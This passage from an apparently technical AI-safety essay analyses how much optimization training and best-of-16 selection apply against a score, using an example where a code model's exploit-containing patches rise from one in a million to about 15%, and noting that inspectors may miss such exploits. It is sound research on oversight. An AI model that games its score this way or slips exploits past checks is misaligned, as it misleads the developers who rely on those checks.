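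The twin's cost is unknown, like the checkpoint's. If both the twin and the trained sampler wrote an exploit 1% of the time, the developer could conclude that the score probably didn't cause the exploits, but 1% of the patches would still contain one.

### Uniform and description-length measures

One way to avoid trained models altogether is to measure from a mathematical distribution. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, asks how improbable it would be to get an outcome at least as good without any optimization. The answer, expressed in bits, is

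$$\log_2\frac{1}{\mu(\text{outcomes ranked at least as high})},$$

where μ is a measure of the possible outcomes. If there are 1,000 equally weighted patches, hitting the best one takes about 10 bits, or 6.91 nats. No training can contaminate μ, and it stays the same for every model.

For text, a uniform measure gives numbers too large to be useful. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, any 100-token patch has a log probability of −1,151 nats under it. A language model that averages one nat of uncertainty per token therefore has a KL divergence of 1,051 nats from uniform, mostly because it writes code instead of random symbols. The 1.84 nats from best-of-16 would be hard to notice beside that divergence.

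Yudkowsky recognizes that people usually measure from a different starting point, so a solution that seems obvious to them doesn't seem improbable, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard. He also notes that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did their optimization once, while the program has to search for good moves in every game. Similarly, developers train a model once but repeat selection for every answer.

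Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the measure depends on the size of the space and ignores the number of attempts. One described an AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads. By this measure, the AI exerts about one bit of optimization, even if it makes sure of the result by vaporizing the coin and building a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy). A small number of bits therefore doesn't imply small side effects.

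Another commenter compared two kinds of 10-million-bit string. A few lines of code can make all the bits the same, but only two strings qualify, so under a uniform distribution this counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. Far more strings encode a pleasant song, so writing one counts as less optimization, though it is much harder. A further comment suggested weighting outcomes by the length of the shortest programs that produce them, which would greatly reduce the figure for the repetitive string. In general, nobody can compute these weights exactly.

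Quantilizers face an objection when the base distribution is a description-length measure, which assigns a weight of roughly $2^{-n}$ to a strategy that takes $n$ bits to describe. Up to a constant number of bits, a quantilizer with $q=2^{-n}$ therefore does at least as well as the best $n$-bit strategy. Conversely, a list of about $2^n$ pseudo-random strategies will probably include one from the top $2^{-n}$ of the measure, and its position on the list takes about $n$ bits to state. So a quantilizer with $q=2^{-30}$ performs about as well as a maximizer that can output only 30 bits. On this argument, researchers who don't trust the maximizer have no reason to trust the quantilizer.

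The argument is sound for this base distribution, but it doesn't carry over to others. Almost all random motor commands just make a coffee-making robot twitch, so q has to be tiny before the robot does anything useful. If people operating the robot by joystick succeed half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer based on their behaviour already picks only successes, which takes two bits of selection. How dangerous those two bits are depends on what the operators do. A model that imitates the operators is a partial exception, because in a new situation an ideal Bayesian imitator also keeps some weight on every simple program.

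### Different claims need different baselines

Total selection has to be measured from a baseline with no training on the score, such as the earlier checkpoint or a twin. For a claim about expected harm, the baseline has to be one whose harm someone has measured. A claim that the score can still be trusted requires measuring from the distribution on which the score's accuracy was checked.

The earlier exploit example shows why one can't replace another. Training raised the exploit's probability from one patch in a million to 1%, and best-of-16 raised it to 14.9%. The most useful fact is that about one returned patch in seven had become at least 10,000 times as likely. The final system's divergence from the checkpoint, about 3.2 nats, doesn't show this because it is an average. A developer who listed the log ratios of a few dozen returned patches would probably see it and could read those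 patches.

But measuring from the checkpoint gives no useful limit on harm here. Training contributes a factor of 10,000 and selection a factor of 16, so the bound is 160,000 times the checkpoint's cost. If the developer knew that cost to be exactly one in a million, the limit would be 16%. After 10,000 clean draws from the checkpoint, the developer knows only that its cost is below 0.03%, which puts the limit far above 100%.

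Now suppose that the developer checked the score on patches from the checkpoint, and that its only error is to overrate the exploit by 1. The average squared error is then one in a million. For the final system, the average ratio to the checkpoint is about 22,000, so the error limit is

$$\sqrt{22{,}000\times 10^{-6}}\approx 0.149,$$

which matches the actual average error. Best-of-16 applied directly to the checkpoint would have an average ratio of about 8 and an error limit of 0.3%. In practice the developer wouldn't know the figure of one in a million. A clean check of 5,000 patches leaves room for an error rate of 0.06%, and the same calculation then gives a limit above 1. The right conclusion would be that the old accuracy check says nothing useful about the new system.

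If the current sampler is the baseline, about ten of 1,000 independently checked draws would be exploits. The 95% upper limit on the sampler's exploit rate would be about 1.7%, and best-of-16 could raise that to at most 27%. Of the three measurements, only this one gives a realistic limit from a practical number of checks. If the inspectors didn't recognize the exploit, they would count no failures and report a best-of-16 limit of 4.8%, about a third of the true rate.

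### What a report of limited optimization has to disclose

A statement such as "we applied only 1.84 nats of optimization" leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret it. An adequate report would include the following.

- Whether the claim concerns total selection, expected harm or the reliability of the score.
- The exact model or data used as the baseline, when the developer chose it, and any training it had on the same score, on related scores or on outputs from models trained with them.
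- Everything done with the score since that point, including training steps, penalty strength, reference resets, the number of candidates per choice and the number of choices per task.
- The total divergence from the baseline for complete answers, together with the largest log ratios among the returned answers. A figure per token, or one measured since the last reset, is not a substitute.
- Which answers the developer used to check the score's accuracy, who or what wrote them, and how much more likely the final system makes the answers it returns.
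- How the developer measured cost, with the number of draws, the number of failures, the tasks covered and an estimate of how many failures the check misses.
- Whether training or selection used the same check, and whether the model has changed since the measurement.
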